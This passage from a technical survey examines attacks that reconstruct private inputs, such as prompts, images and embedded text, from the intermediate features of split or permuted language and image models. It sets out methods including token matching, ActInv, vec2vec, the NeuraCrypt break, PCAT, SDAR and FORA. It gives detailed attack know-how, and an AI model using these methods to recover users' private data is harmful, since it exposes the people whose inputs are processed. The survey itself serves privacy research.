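If the client has shuffled the numbers within each vector, the host sorts both vectors before comparing them. For example, the features (3, 1, 2) and their shuffled version (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). If the client has shuffled the positions of the tokens, the host compares each candidate with every remaining vector. Only one vector can belong to the first token, because all the others also depend on earlier text. When the client used both shuffles, the host combined the two methods and still recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama.

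They also tried to disturb the match by adding random noise to the input embeddings, putting a random embedding before the prompt, and quantizing the model (storing its numbers with fewer bits). For Gemma, the table gives the best ROUGE-L score over the six depths and the model's score on a general benchmark as a percentage of its normal score.

| Change | No shuffle | Both shuffles | Benchmark performance |
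|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random embedding before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

The summary of *Hidden No More* calls the attack effective against "various permutation and noise-based defenses", which holds for shuffles alone, noise alone and quantization, but not for a shuffle combined with a little noise. That combination defeated this version of the attack without measurably reducing performance (scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation). Thomas and colleagues treat it as a possible defence and warn that a better attack might still succeed. Their own proposal, Cascade, instead divides the prompt's token positions among several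 hosts, giving up cryptographic guarantees for speed.

### What happened to STIP

In PermLLM, one of the three protocols the team examined, the parties running the model see shuffled features at certain steps, so the attack applies directly. The attack needs an extra step against STIP and Centaur. The team's company, Ritual, describes the main attack in its blog post *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* in a setting where every party knows the weights. A STIP server has shuffled weights for the transformer layers and the output layer, but only the users have the embedding table, so the server can't run candidate tokens through the model from the beginning.

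Thomas and colleagues offer two ways around this. One applies to the many models that use the same table for their input embeddings and output layer. A STIP server for such a model already has a shuffled copy of the table. It sorts the numbers within each column of this copy and within each embedding that arrives from a user, then uses the matches to work out how the two shuffles relate. This only works if no two tokens have the same numbers in a different order. Thomas and colleagues confirmed that the embedding tables of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models meet this condition.

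If the two tables differ, the server can build a list of embeddings from its traffic. Each time a user sends the word "patient", for example, the same numbers arrive in some order, and sorting them always gives the same vector. Changing the permutation for every request therefore doesn't hide the repetition. The server still has to find out which entry stands for which token, but this is a simple substitution cipher, which it can solve with enough traffic from how often the entries occur and where they appear.

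The second route matters for the strict case because it requires no queries, matched pairs or copy of the embedding table. The only outside knowledge it needs is how people write. Thomas and colleagues present it as an argument and give no recovery rate, so it is unclear how much traffic the server would need.

The attack also undermines STIP's theoretical defence. Yuan and colleagues measured leakage by distance correlation, a statistic for how strongly two random quantities depend on each other, and relied on the bound

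$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi, A}\left[\text{Corr}(x, xA\pi)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{B}\left[\text{Corr}(x, xB)\right]$$

Here A is a random d × d matrix, and B is a random d × 1 matrix that reduces the embedding x to one number. So, on average, the shuffled data correlate with x no more than that one number does. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence of privacy. In their measurements, the correlation for shuffled embeddings fell from 0.14 to 0.017 as the embeddings grew longer.

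Thomas and colleagues object that a single number may be enough to tell one token from another, since the attacker only has to choose from a finite list. They also note that the bound treats each embedding separately, whereas a transformer mixes information between tokens. Their broadest objection is that distance correlation doesn't measure whether anyone can recover the input. They prove this with an artificial pair of variables, but STIP itself is a more convincing example, because a shuffle can have a very low distance correlation with the original and still contain all of its numbers.

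### Searching for the whole prompt at once

Fan and Wang get similar results with ActInv, which searches for all the tokens together. The server starts with random embeddings, runs them through the client's layers and measures the distance between the result and the real features. It knows the weights, so it can calculate how each number in the embeddings affects that distance. It adjusts the numbers over 2,000 rounds to reduce the distance, then finds the entry in the model's embedding table nearest to each adjusted embedding, which identifies the token.

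In the experiments, the client held the first five blocks of each of ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families. One set of prompts contained general questions, and the other contained patients' questions to doctors. For the six Qwen3 models, precision (the share of recovered tokens that were correct) and recall (the share of original tokens recovered) were both over 98%. The smallest Falcon3 model had the weakest results, with precision of about 96% to 97% and recall of about 92%.

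Noise helped only when it also ruined the model's answers. On the smallest Qwen3 model and the general questions, precision was still 94.5% at a noise level of 0.1 and fell to 3.6% at a level of 1, which made the answers unusable. Fan and Wang call the effect of setting small features to zero modest even when the client removes 70% of them, but it seems larger than that, since precision on the same model and questions fell from 99.8% to 69.6%. Keeping more layers on the device also helped somewhat. When the client removed half the features, precision fell from 99.8% with two blocks on the device to 77.7% with seven.

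### Without the client's weights

Neither attack can run as described if f is secret. Thomas and colleagues' server has to compute f for every candidate token, and Fan and Wang's has to compute how the output of f changes with its input. A server with only g can run the model forwards from z, but it cannot compute the z that a candidate prompt would produce. ActInv also needs the embedding table to turn its result back into words.

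The server could try both attacks with a substitute client f̂, and a simple calculation shows how accurate the substitute must be for token matching. Suppose the features of any two candidates at a given step are at least Δ apart under the real f, and f̂ is never wrong by more than e. The correct token then lies within e of the observed features, and every other token lies at least Δ − e away. The match is certain to be correct if

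$$e < \Delta / 2$$

A lightly fine-tuned public model might satisfy this. If the developer trained the client half from scratch, the server has no pairs to measure e from. It can test whether f̂ works with g, but that test doesn't reveal e. The high scores with noise and no shuffle suggest that matching tolerates some error. But those errors were random, and a poor substitute could be wrong in the same direction for thousands of tokens.

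Images add another difficulty for token matching. Even with the weights of f, a server can't list every possible photograph as it can list a vocabulary, and a convolutional network has no left-to-right order that would let the server recover one pixel at a time. ActInv's gradual search is easier to apply to images, and He and colleagues' white-box image attack works in much the same way, but it also needs the weights.

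The experiments show that the features of a language model usually contain enough information to identify the prompt, even deep in the network. This information is still there when the client half is secret, but the server lacks the means to read it. STIP shows that this protection can fail even without a leak if f treats each token separately. Transformer layers on the client's side make a list of repeated features much less useful, because the same word then produces different features after different text. The first few tokens of a prompt are an exception because they have little or no text before them. Common openings would still produce features that the server can recognise from one prompt to the next.

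## What can be learned without matched inputs and features

A server that can query the client half doesn't need to understand it. It can run its public inputs x′₁, …, x′ₘ through f and train a decoder D on the resulting pairs, as Hoefler and colleagues did, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\|D(f(x'_j)) - x'_j\right\|^2$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, since every example comes with its right answer.

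In the strict case nothing connects the public inputs X′ to the private features Z, but the server can still look for a substitute client f̂ whose features f̂(X′) have the same distribution as Z and produce correct answers when passed to g. Several substitutes may meet both conditions and still disagree about which input produced a given z. Statisticians call f identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would rule out every candidate except the true one. When f is not identifiable, the server cannot single it out by logging more traffic or training for longer.

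### Two numbers and an unknown matrix

Let the private input be two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The client half doubles the first number and leaves the second alone:

$$f(x) = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (2x_1,\; x_2)$$

The server half returns the sign of z₁. Suppose the server has unlimited public data from the same distribution as the private data and knows that f is a matrix multiplication, which is more than the strict case allows.

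Two queries are enough to find A. The input (1, 0) produces (2, 0), the first column of A, and (0, 1) produces (0, 1), the second column. Any two linearly independent inputs would also work. The server can then compute x = A⁻¹z for every entry in its log.

Without queries, the server can measure the covariance of z. A normal distribution with mean zero has no other properties, so Z contains no further information about A. A candidate matrix B gives the public data the covariance BBᵀ, and it fits whenever

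$$BB^{\top} = AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every matrix B = AQ satisfies this if Q is orthogonal, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Orthogonal matrices rotate or mirror the inputs without changing their lengths. A server that chooses B reconstructs B⁻¹z = Qᵀx, which is the true input rotated by an unknown angle and perhaps mirrored.

Labelled public data narrow the choice. The correct label for x is the sign of x₁. With the candidate AQ, g returns the sign of q·x instead, where q is the first row of Q. If q points 45 degrees away from (1, 0), a quarter of the labels come out wrong. Only q = (1, 0) gets them all right, and this leaves two candidates:

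$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \pm 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The server now knows x₁ exactly and x₂ except for its sign. It needed both the covariance and the labels to learn this. A matrix that multiplies x₁ by 5 and x₂ by 7 would be consistent with the labels alone, so a substitute trained only to make g output the correct labels can reconstruct inputs very badly.

The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate, first with matching public data and then with public data in which x₂ has variance 4.

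| What the server does about x₂ | Public variance 1 | Public variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right sign | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses the wrong sign | 2 | 4.5 |
| Guesses x₂ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the server picks the wrong sign, its error in x₂ is 2x₂, and the squared error averages 4, or 2 per coordinate. Choosing the sign at random gives an expected error of 1 per coordinate, so the server does better by guessing zero for x₂. But the error score understates the leak. The server still learns the size of x₂, which may be the sensitive part. It lacks only one sign for the whole log, because the same A produced every entry, and one matched pair with x₂ ≠ 0 would reveal that sign.

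In the last column, the public values of x₂ vary more than the private ones. The server sees that z₂ has variance 1, concludes that f halves x₂, and so doubles z₂. Even with the right sign, it gets 2x₂, which is no better than guessing zero. The server cannot detect the mistake from Z, because the features are the same whether the client half shrinks x₂ or the private values vary less. Smaller shifts cause much less error. If the public variance is v, the error with the right sign is (√v − 1)²/2, which is 0.09 for v = 2.

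The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose there are d independent standard normal inputs, f doubles the first and leaves the rest unchanged, and g again returns the sign of z₁. The labels fix the first direction, but any orthogonal matrix of size d − 1 can still act on the others. Such a matrix has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, or 306,153 when d = 784, the number of pixels in a LeNet image. A server that picks one at random has an expected error of 2(d − 1)/d per coordinate, twice what it would get by setting the unresolved coordinates to zero. If g depended on k directions of z instead of one, labels could fix up to k of them, leaving the other d − k ambiguous up to an orthogonal matrix.

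### Inputs that trade places

A similar obstacle remains for real images, which are not independent normal numbers. Let m be an invertible map that rearranges the inputs without changing their distribution, such as the sign flip above. The substitute f(m(x)) then produces features with the same distribution as f(x). Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, call such a map a measure-preserving automorphism and cite results showing that nearly every continuous distribution has one.

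An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the problem. A network has to learn a 90-degree rotation from separate sets of upright and rotated digits, without any matched pairs. Six methods that only match the two distributions produced convincing rotated digits, but often the wrong ones. For example, a 7 could become another digit. Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, compared with 0.35 for a method that also used digit labels.

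Labels help because the learner can match the distributions class by class, so a false rearrangement has to preserve the distribution of every class. A server in a two-part split can do the same by sorting the features according to g(z) and the public inputs according to their labels. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) cites a theorem in which two classes can be enough, but the classes have to differ in the right ways. In the example with two numbers, x₂ has the same distribution whether the label is plus or minus, so sorting by label doesn't rule out the flip. Input details unrelated to the task are the hardest to determine this way, and in a photograph or a medical scan they may include the most private ones.

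### Lopsided data and independent components

Normal distributions are particularly unhelpful to the server, because a cloud of independent standard normal points has the same distribution after any rotation or reflection. Suppose x₂ instead has a long right tail, like an exponential waiting time with its mean subtracted. Then z₂ also has a long right tail, and the wrong sign would put the tail on the left, so the server can tell which sign is correct without queries or labels.

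Independent component analysis (ICA) systematically uses departures from the normal distribution, usually to recover independent sources from linear mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains the standard argument, due to Comon. Analyzing the covariance first reduces the unknown mixing matrix to an orthogonal one, which is as far as the server got above. The independence of the sources then determines the rest, except for their order and scale, provided at most one source is normal.

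The server's problem is easier than the usual one because the server has samples of x as well as z. Statisticians study this version as unlinked regression, where the predictors and responses are in separate files and no key connects the rows. *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani, 2025) reviews what the files can reveal. If a single response is a weighted sum of independent standard normal predictors, every weight vector of the right length fits equally well, so the solutions form a sphere. If there are at least two responses and the predictors are independent, non-normal and of equal variance, the only false solutions reorder the predictors or flip their signs, as long as no two predictors enter the responses in the same proportions. This leaves at most 8 candidates for two identically distributed, symmetric predictors and at most 48 for three.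 One matched pair will almost always identify the right candidate.

Privacy researchers studied this problem long before split learning. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan explored using ICA to break schemes that hide a database by applying a secret rotation. In *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006) treated attackers with known input-output pairs separately from attackers with only a known sample, a distinction similar to the one between matched pairs and public data in split learning.

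ICA loses its guarantee when f is nonlinear, as a neural network is. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces this to a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, who showed that infinitely many nonlinear solutions produce independent components. For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square, and each ring of a disc inside the square is turned by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. This twist moves most of the points in the disc but preserves areas, so the points are still spread evenly and their two coordinates are still independent. A server that can't rule out such a twist in f therefore can't tell the original inputs from the twisted ones. The same paper notes that an additional variable, such as a class label, can restore identifiability, up to the order of the components and a separate distortion of each, if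 the sources' distributions differ enough between classes.

### Limits on the client half

The twist is a rather contrived function for a network to compute, and a server may be able to rule it out with an assumption about f. In the example with two numbers, a server that knew A was diagonal with positive entries could compute A from the covariance. For nonlinear functions, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that suitable assumptions about the mixing function alone, such as sparsity, are enough to identify the sources up to their order and a separate distortion of each.

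Sparsity here means that each input number affects only a few of the outputs. It is a plausible assumption for the first layers of a convolutional network, where a filter covers a small patch of the image, and becomes less plausible with every further layer. Shrestha and colleagues combine it with a single matched pair. They look for the map with the fewest dependencies between inputs and outputs that matches the two distributions and gets the one pair right. Their proof has three steps:

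1. Sparsity reduces the candidates to those that reorder the inputs and distort each one separately.
2. Matching the distributions leaves a finite number of these.
3. One random matched pair rules out every false candidate with probability one.

On the rotated digits, Shrestha and colleagues reached an error of 0.20 with one pair, lower than the error of the method with a label for every image. Turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs was harder and took ten pairs. They attribute the difference to imperfect sparsity and imperfect training. The theorem also assumes that the map is invertible, and a client half that discards detail is not invertible.

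The result suggests that a server that has narrowed f down to a finite list may need only one query to identify it, but may be unable to choose from the list at all without one. In the strict case the server doesn't know the architecture either, although it could reasonably guess that an image model begins with convolutions.

### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Networks trained on similar data may also arrange their features in similar ways, which gives the server something to compare Z with. The evidence comes mainly from text embeddings. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has obtained a database of embeddings but not the texts. The attacker can't query the encoder and doesn't know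 its architecture or training data. The attacker has a different encoder and knows only something general about the texts, such as that they are in English. This is close to the strict case with an encoder in place of f, except that the attacker has nothing like g.

The vec2vec method translates the unknown embeddings into the space of the attacker's encoder, where existing tools can extract information from them. It trains a translator against discriminators, which are networks trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. This matches the distributions, but that is not enough by itself, so vec2vec adds three requirements. Mapping an embedding into the method's internal space and back should recover it, as should translating it to the other encoder's space and back. Translation should also preserve the similarities between embeddings.

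Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, taken from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, with no overlap between the two sets. They measured how often the correct embedding, among 8,192 candidates, was the closest to the translated one. Six of the 20 combinations of text encoders were easy because both encoders derived from the same base model, and even untranslated embeddings matched at least 99% of the time. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched 82% to 100% of the time.

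A text-recovery tool can extract some information from translated embeddings. In a test on 50 company emails, a language model classified the recovered text as revealing something about as many as 80% of the emails for the best combinations of encoders. This is a loose standard. An email to John about the day's trades was recovered as a phrase about future transactions and "John G", which conveys the subject but not the wording.

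The method was fragile, however. It succeeded 91% of the time for one combination, but removing any of several components reduced that rate to zero. In a test with fewer embeddings from the unknown encoder, it succeeded 81% of the time with 50,000 embeddings and 1% of the time with 10,000. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time.

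Medical records were harder than Wikipedia, with success rates of 1% to 60% for encoders with different base models. Even this test favored the attacker, because the translator had trained on the unknown encoder's embeddings of Wikipedia passages. A hosting company that received only medical text would not have those embeddings.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removed much of the fragility with a simpler method that does without discriminators. It works as follows:

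1. Group the embeddings of each encoder into 20 clusters and compute how similar the cluster centres are to one another.
2. Pair the clusters of the two encoders so that these similarities agree as well as possible. Repeat this with 30 different clusterings to reduce the effect of mistakes.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarity to the paired centres, and use the descriptions to find approximate partners in the other space.
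4. Fit an orthogonal matrix to these partners, then improve the partners and the matrix in turn.

Success was between 96% and 100% for all 20 combinations, with about 26,000 passages per encoder. Runs on one combination sometimes converged to a worse solution, with about 90% success. A run took under ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec.

Dar's result fits the worked example well. The unknown was again mostly an orthogonal matrix, which could be determined because text embeddings form clusters, unlike points drawn from a normal distribution. A theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also supports this, giving conditions under which encoders trained separately, even on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation. The hypothesis in the title, from Huh and colleagues in 2024,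 is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve.

Researchers still dispute how far this convergence extends. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a challenge by Gröger and colleagues, who recalibrated the similarity scores against randomly paired inputs. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that separately trained vision and language models are much less alike than two models of the same kind, and warns that a model's depth and width can distort the scores. Every reconstruction attack on embeddings compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still needs access to either the encoder or leaked pairs.

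For split models, the embedding results show that a server can sometimes succeed without any matched pairs, but not that it usually can. Both methods handle one vector per passage, from encoders trained to place similar meanings close together. The first few layers of a language model produce one vector per token and aren't trained this way, so the geometry of their features may suit these methods less well.

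### NeuraCrypt and its secret random encoder

There is no reason to expect an encoder that never learned from data to share a geometry with trained ones. *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) bases a privacy scheme on such an encoder. A hospital passes its chest X-rays through a secret neural network with random weights and publishes the results with the diagnoses, so that outsiders can train a diagnostic model on the encoded images. The secret network cuts each image into 256 patches, turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and shuffles the patches. Diagnostic accuracy barely changed. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, models scored 80 on average with or without the encoding on one dataset, and 79 with it and 77 without it on another.

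Yala and colleagues analyse privacy by asking which encoders an attacker can't rule out. One of their examples has only five possible images, of which 1 and 2 show a disease. The hospital holds images 2, 3 and 4, and the attacker knows that the hospital chose one of six encoders. Three of the six fit the published codes and labels, and they imply that the hospital holds {2, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} or {1, 4, 5}. The attacker can't tell which set is right, but still learns that the hospital holds image 4, because all three sets include it. In the earlier example, all the remaining candidates agreed on the size of x₂ in the same way.

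Privacy would be perfect in this sense if the hospital chose at random among all one-to-one maps that send each image to an image with the same label. The hospital would need to know every possible image and its label to do this. Yala and colleagues therefore used random networks as an approximation. They had no proof for it and tested the networks with attacks.

In the main test by Yala and colleagues, the attacker had the encoded images, the original images and the labels, but not the pairing between them. It knew the encoder's architecture and trained a substitute to match the distribution of the encodings. For a simple linear encoder, the substitute's error was 0.43 times that of a baseline that always predicts the average encoding. For NeuraCrypt, the ratio was 7.97 with two layers and 4.44 with seven, and Yala and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness. But a substitute whose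 encodings had the right mean and variance could not exceed a ratio of 4, even if it paired every image with the worst possible encoding. Both NeuraCrypt ratios are above 4, so the attack had failed to match the distribution, and its failure is weak evidence about whether a better attack would have found the encoder.

Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) soon published a better attack in *NeuraCrypt is not private*. They solved a public challenge in which the attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in scrambled order and has to pair them up. Because they knew how NeuraCrypt draws its random networks, they could draw any number of their own and use them to produce matched pairs. They trained a function on these pairs to judge whether a patch and an encoding belong together under an encoder it has never seen. Its accuracy reached 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

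Carlini and colleagues then built on this small advantage by combining the patches of each image, which let them pair about 2% of the images correctly. They also worked out from the encodings how NeuraCrypt had shuffled the patches, and undoing the shuffle raised the share to about half. That was enough to train a copy of the secret encoder, because the errors in the other pairs were random and the correct pairs outweighed them. With the copy, they paired all 14,643 X-rays correctly, in under six hours on one machine.

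The attack broke a secret encoder without queries or leaked pairs, but it used the original images and exact knowledge of how the encoder was sampled. A server in the strict case has neither. A second NeuraCrypt challenge is closer to that case because the attacker gets only similar public X-rays. Carlini and colleagues did not solve it and acknowledged that their attack needs some known originals.

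Yala and colleagues replied that the second challenge is the realistic one, since an attacker who already has every image has no reason to attack. Carlini and colleagues answered that a patient could obtain known data by having a scan at the hospital and looking at it. They also objected that the second challenge measures success by how well the attacker imitates the encoder on new images. An encoder that published the raw image followed by a long random code would pass this test, because no attacker could predict the code, even though everyone could see the images. Yala and colleagues responded that recovering the original data would also count as a solution. For split models, scoring the reconstructed inputs is the safer test, because a server may recover x without finding f.

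## Reconstructing private inputs with a substitute client

A server that cannot run inputs through the client half, f, can train a substitute client, f̂, and invert that instead. Because the server owns f̂, it can feed it any input, read all its internal values and compute every gradient. How much the server learns about the private inputs depends on how closely f̂ resembles f, and the attacks differ mainly in how they make f̂ resemble f.

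### Training through the frozen server half

He and colleagues attack a finished model in two steps. In the first, the server connects an untrained substitute to g and trains the combination to classify labelled public images. Only the substitute's weights change, while g stays frozen. If φ stands for a candidate substitute and y′ⱼ for the label of the public image x′ⱼ, the server looks for

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{CE}\big(g(\phi(x'_j)),\, y'_j\big)$$

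CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a picture of a 7, the cross-entropy is 0.11 if the model gives the class 7 a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives it 10%.

Since g carries information about how f arranges its features, a substitute that lets g produce correct outputs should arrange its features similarly. The substitute doesn't need f's architecture. In the experiments, f and the substitute were both convolutional networks, but they differed in the number of layers and in the number and size of their filters.

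In the second step, the server takes features z from its log and searches for an image that the substitute maps close to z:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\hat f(x) - z\|^2 + \lambda\, \text{TV}(x)$$

TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckled images. He and colleagues set λ to zero for cuts before the first fully connected layer, where the features alone determine the image, and to 0.1 for later cuts. Their white-box attack is the same search with the real f, so comparing the two shows what the server loses by using a substitute. Their results on the MNIST digits were:

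| Access to f | First convolution: PSNR | SSIM | Second convolution: PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 39.69 dB | 1.00 | 15.10 dB | 0.60 |
| Black-box | 40.72 dB | 0.99 | 20.81 dB | 0.80 |
| Query-free | 17.86 dB | 0.64 | 8.03 dB | 0.38 |

At the first cut, using a substitute raises the mean squared error about 150 times, from 0.0001 to 0.016, but the digits remain recognisable. He and colleagues also count the second cut as a successful recovery. Its SSIM is above their threshold of 0.3, but its PSNR is below their threshold of 10 dB. The uniform grey image described earlier scores slightly over 10 dB on these digits, and a completely black one scores about 9.5 dB. So at the second cut, the attack recovered some of the digits' structure, but its pixel values were less accurate than those of a blank image.

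### Correct labels, wrong features

Zhu and colleagues tried a version of this attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are more complex than handwritten digits, and a ResNet-20, a network with nine blocks of convolutional layers. At split level 7, the client runs seven of these blocks, or 15 of the network's 20 layers. During training, after each normal update of f and g, the server trained f̂ on a batch of labelled public images with g frozen. Freezing g also kept the server within the protocol, which allows updates to g only from the client's data. To invert f̂, the server trained a decoder D on its own pairs of x′ and f̂(x′).

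Together, f̂ and g reached about the same classification loss on public images as the real model did on private ones, and D rebuilt the public images accurately. But when the server gave D the real client's features, the error did not converge and the images were badly distorted. In a nearly identical version that also gave D the labels, the error on private images was 0.061. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a variance of about 0.063, so filling every image with the dataset's average colour would have done almost as well.

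Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, because f̂ is trained only on the server's images, which differ from the client's. This may contribute, but the two sets were halves of the same dataset, so a difference in distribution can't explain much. Another possible explanation is that many different clients work equally well with g, as in the example with two numbers, and nothing in the loss favours the real one.

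*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) also trains the substitute using labels alone. Its main goal is to steal the client half's function so that the server can classify new images without the client, and g helps greatly with this. With a LeNet cut after its second layer and one labelled digit per class, a server training a whole model by itself reached 51% accuracy. Training only a substitute in front of the finished g raised this to 83%, compared with 99% for the real model.

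PCAT improves on this by training the substitute alongside the client, so the substitute follows every intermediate version of g. The server picks public images with the same labels as the client's current batch, which brings the substitute's gradients closer to the client's. It may also skip the first batches, while g is still unstable. To reconstruct inputs, the server trains a decoder on the substitute's features and then adjusts each decoded image until the substitute's output is close to z.

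High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction, though. In one PCAT experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the client added increasing amounts of noise to its features. The substitute's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.5%, but the reconstruction error also rose, from 0.036 to 0.369. Gao and Zhang think the noise slowed the real model's training, which helped the substitute keep up.

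PCAT needs only a few labelled images for the same task, and the server can collect these from any public source. In most of Gao and Zhang's experiments, however, the images came from the client's own training set, which helps explain why later papers disagree about what the attack requires. The overlap also makes the results look better than those a server with only public data would probably get.

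### Comparing the features as well

Zhu and colleagues' full attack, SDAR, adds a direct comparison between the substitute's features and the real ones. It uses a discriminator, d₁, which estimates the probability that features came from the real client. The server trains d₁ to minimise

$$L_{d_1} = \text{BCE}\big(d_1(\hat f(X')),\, 0\big) + \text{BCE}\big(d_1(Z),\, 1\big)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the two-class version of the loss above, with 1 for real features and 0 for imitations. The server then trains the substitute both to give correct labels and to deceive d₁:

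$$L_{\hat f} = \text{CE}\big(g(\hat f(X')),\, Y'\big) + \lambda_1\, \text{BCE}\big(d_1(\hat f(X')),\, 1\big)$$

Here Y′ stands for the labels of the public images, and λ₁ sets the weight of the second term. As d₁ gets better at detecting differences, f̂ has to get better at removing them.

A second discriminator, d₂, does the same for the decoder's pictures. It learns to distinguish public images from the pictures that D makes of the private features:

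$$L_{d_2} = \text{BCE}\big(d_2(D(Z)),\, 0\big) + \text{BCE}\big(d_2(X'),\, 1\big)$$

The decoder has to rebuild the public images, for which the server knows the right answer, and also produce convincing pictures from the private features, for which it does not:

$$L_D = \text{MSE}\big(X',\, D(\hat f(X'))\big) + \lambda_2\, \text{BCE}\big(d_2(D(Z)),\, 1\big)$$

In a two-part split the server also gives the labels to D, d₁ and d₂, so that they can compare cats with cats.

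The table shows the mean squared error on private CIFAR-10 images. The split level is the number of blocks in the client half. When the server knew only the input and output sizes of f, not its architecture, it used plain convolutional layers.

| Split level | SDAR, known architecture | SDAR, unknown | PCAT, known | PCAT, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 | 0.0237 | 0.0257 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 | 0.0337 | 0.0289 |
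| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 | 0.0382 | 0.0433 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 | 0.0568 | 0.0545 |

The paper's summary gives an error below 0.025 at level 7 for ResNet-20 with a known architecture. The error is slightly higher when the architecture is unknown. It reaches 0.035 for PlainNet-20, a similar network without the shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers, which is still far better than guessing the average colour.

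Comparing the features accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error. Without d₁, the error at level 7 rose from 0.0212 to 0.0579. Without d₂ it rose only to 0.0234, and without the labels for the decoder and discriminators it rose only to 0.0229. This fits the example with two numbers, where the server needed the covariance of the features as well as the labels.

In a U-shaped split, the server lacks the private labels and the last layers, h. It therefore trains a second substitute, ĥ, so that ĥ(g(f̂(x′))) gives the correct labels for public images, and then guesses the private labels as ĥ(g(z)). Since ĥ easily overfits, the server replaces some public labels with random ones during training. On CIFAR-10, a server using SDAR guessed about 98% of the private labels correctly at every level from 4 to 7, and its image reconstruction errors were close to those in the two-part split. With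 PCAT, the label guesses were no better than chance at level 7.

Without the random labels, SDAR's accuracy fell close to zero in the worst case, below the 10% that guessing would give. The substitutes may have learned a consistent but wrong assignment of classes, as happened with the rotated digits that were swapped.

### Doing without labels or public data

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* uses neither g nor any labels. Its attack, FORA, trains the substitute only to produce features with the same distribution as the real ones. It uses a discriminator like d₁ together with a fixed statistical measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. For a function k that measures the similarity of two feature vectors, the squared discrepancy is

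$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where a and a′ are features from the substitute and b and b′ are features from the real client. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. FORA combines several similarity functions. After training the substitute, the server trains a decoder on its output and applies it to the real features from the last round of training.

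On CIFAR-10, FORA reached 25.9, 22.2 and 18.9 dB at the first three cuts in a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. PCAT reached 22.1, 17.3 and 13.2 dB, although it had 5% of the client's own training images. At the second cut, the cosine similarity between the substitute client's features and the real client's (1 if they point in the same direction) was 0.81 for FORA and 0.59 for PCAT. On CelebA face images, FORA's score fell from 17.7 dB at the first cut to 13.0 dB at the fourth.

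Neither attack recovered anything useful at the fourth cut on CIFAR-10. FORA scored 10.5 dB with an SSIM of 0.03, and PCAT scored 11.1 dB with an SSIM of 0.12. A uniform image in the average colour would score about 12 dB, higher than either. The paper calls FORA's slightly worse result an anomaly.

FORA's success at the early cuts is still surprising, because a substitute client can match the overall distribution of the real client's features while assigning those features to the wrong inputs. It probably succeeds because early convolutional features keep the layout of the image, so a substitute built from similar layers can't easily give one picture the features of a quite different one.

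Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, take the opposite approach and give the server no data at all. The server knows the architecture of f and has to guess both its weights θ and the input. It starts with random weights and alternates between two searches:

$$\tilde x \leftarrow \arg\min_{x}\; \text{MSE}\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(x),\, z\big) + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x), \qquad \tilde\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{MSE}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde x),\, z\big)$$

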